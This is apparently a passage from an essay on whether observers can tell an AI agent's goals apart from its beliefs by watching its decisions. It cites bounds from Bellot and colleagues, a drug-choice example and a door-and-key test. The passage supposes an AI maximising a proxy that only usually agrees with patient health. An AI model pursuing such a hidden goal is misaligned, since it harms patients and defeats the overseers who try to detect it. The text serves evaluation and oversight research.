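Nobody could tell from the AI's earlier decisions which of these models it had learned. Across all the models that fit those decisions, its belief about B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. The range is wider if the AI is maximising something that only usually agrees with the patient's health. With 90% agreement, Bellot and colleagues calculate a range of −64 to +82 points. If observers know nothing about how that goal relates to the patient's health, the range is −100 to +100, so past behaviour doesn't narrow it at all.

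This is a more precise form of a problem that came up in Chess960 and with KataGo, where a bad move could come from a different goal or a mistaken belief. Chess makes the problem easier because the rules determine what each move leads to. A player may overlook a consequence, but an observer with an engine can work it out. A language model working in an office or a hospital has to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and observers have to guess at those predictions.

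More observations can help if they come from different settings. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits tighten when the agent has learned the effects of its actions in several environments and observers have data from all of them. In the medical example, watching the AI treat patients who already take the drug would settle the matter. Telling an AI that something has changed without saying what helps much less, because observers then can't rule out any decision.

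This suggests testing a language model in situations that differ in one known respect, as Arghal and colleagues did when they removed the door and left the key. The tester must still check whether the model detected that the door was gone, which might show in its written reasoning or in a probe of its activations. If it showed in neither, a detour to the key would be no evidence that the model had the key as a goal in itself.
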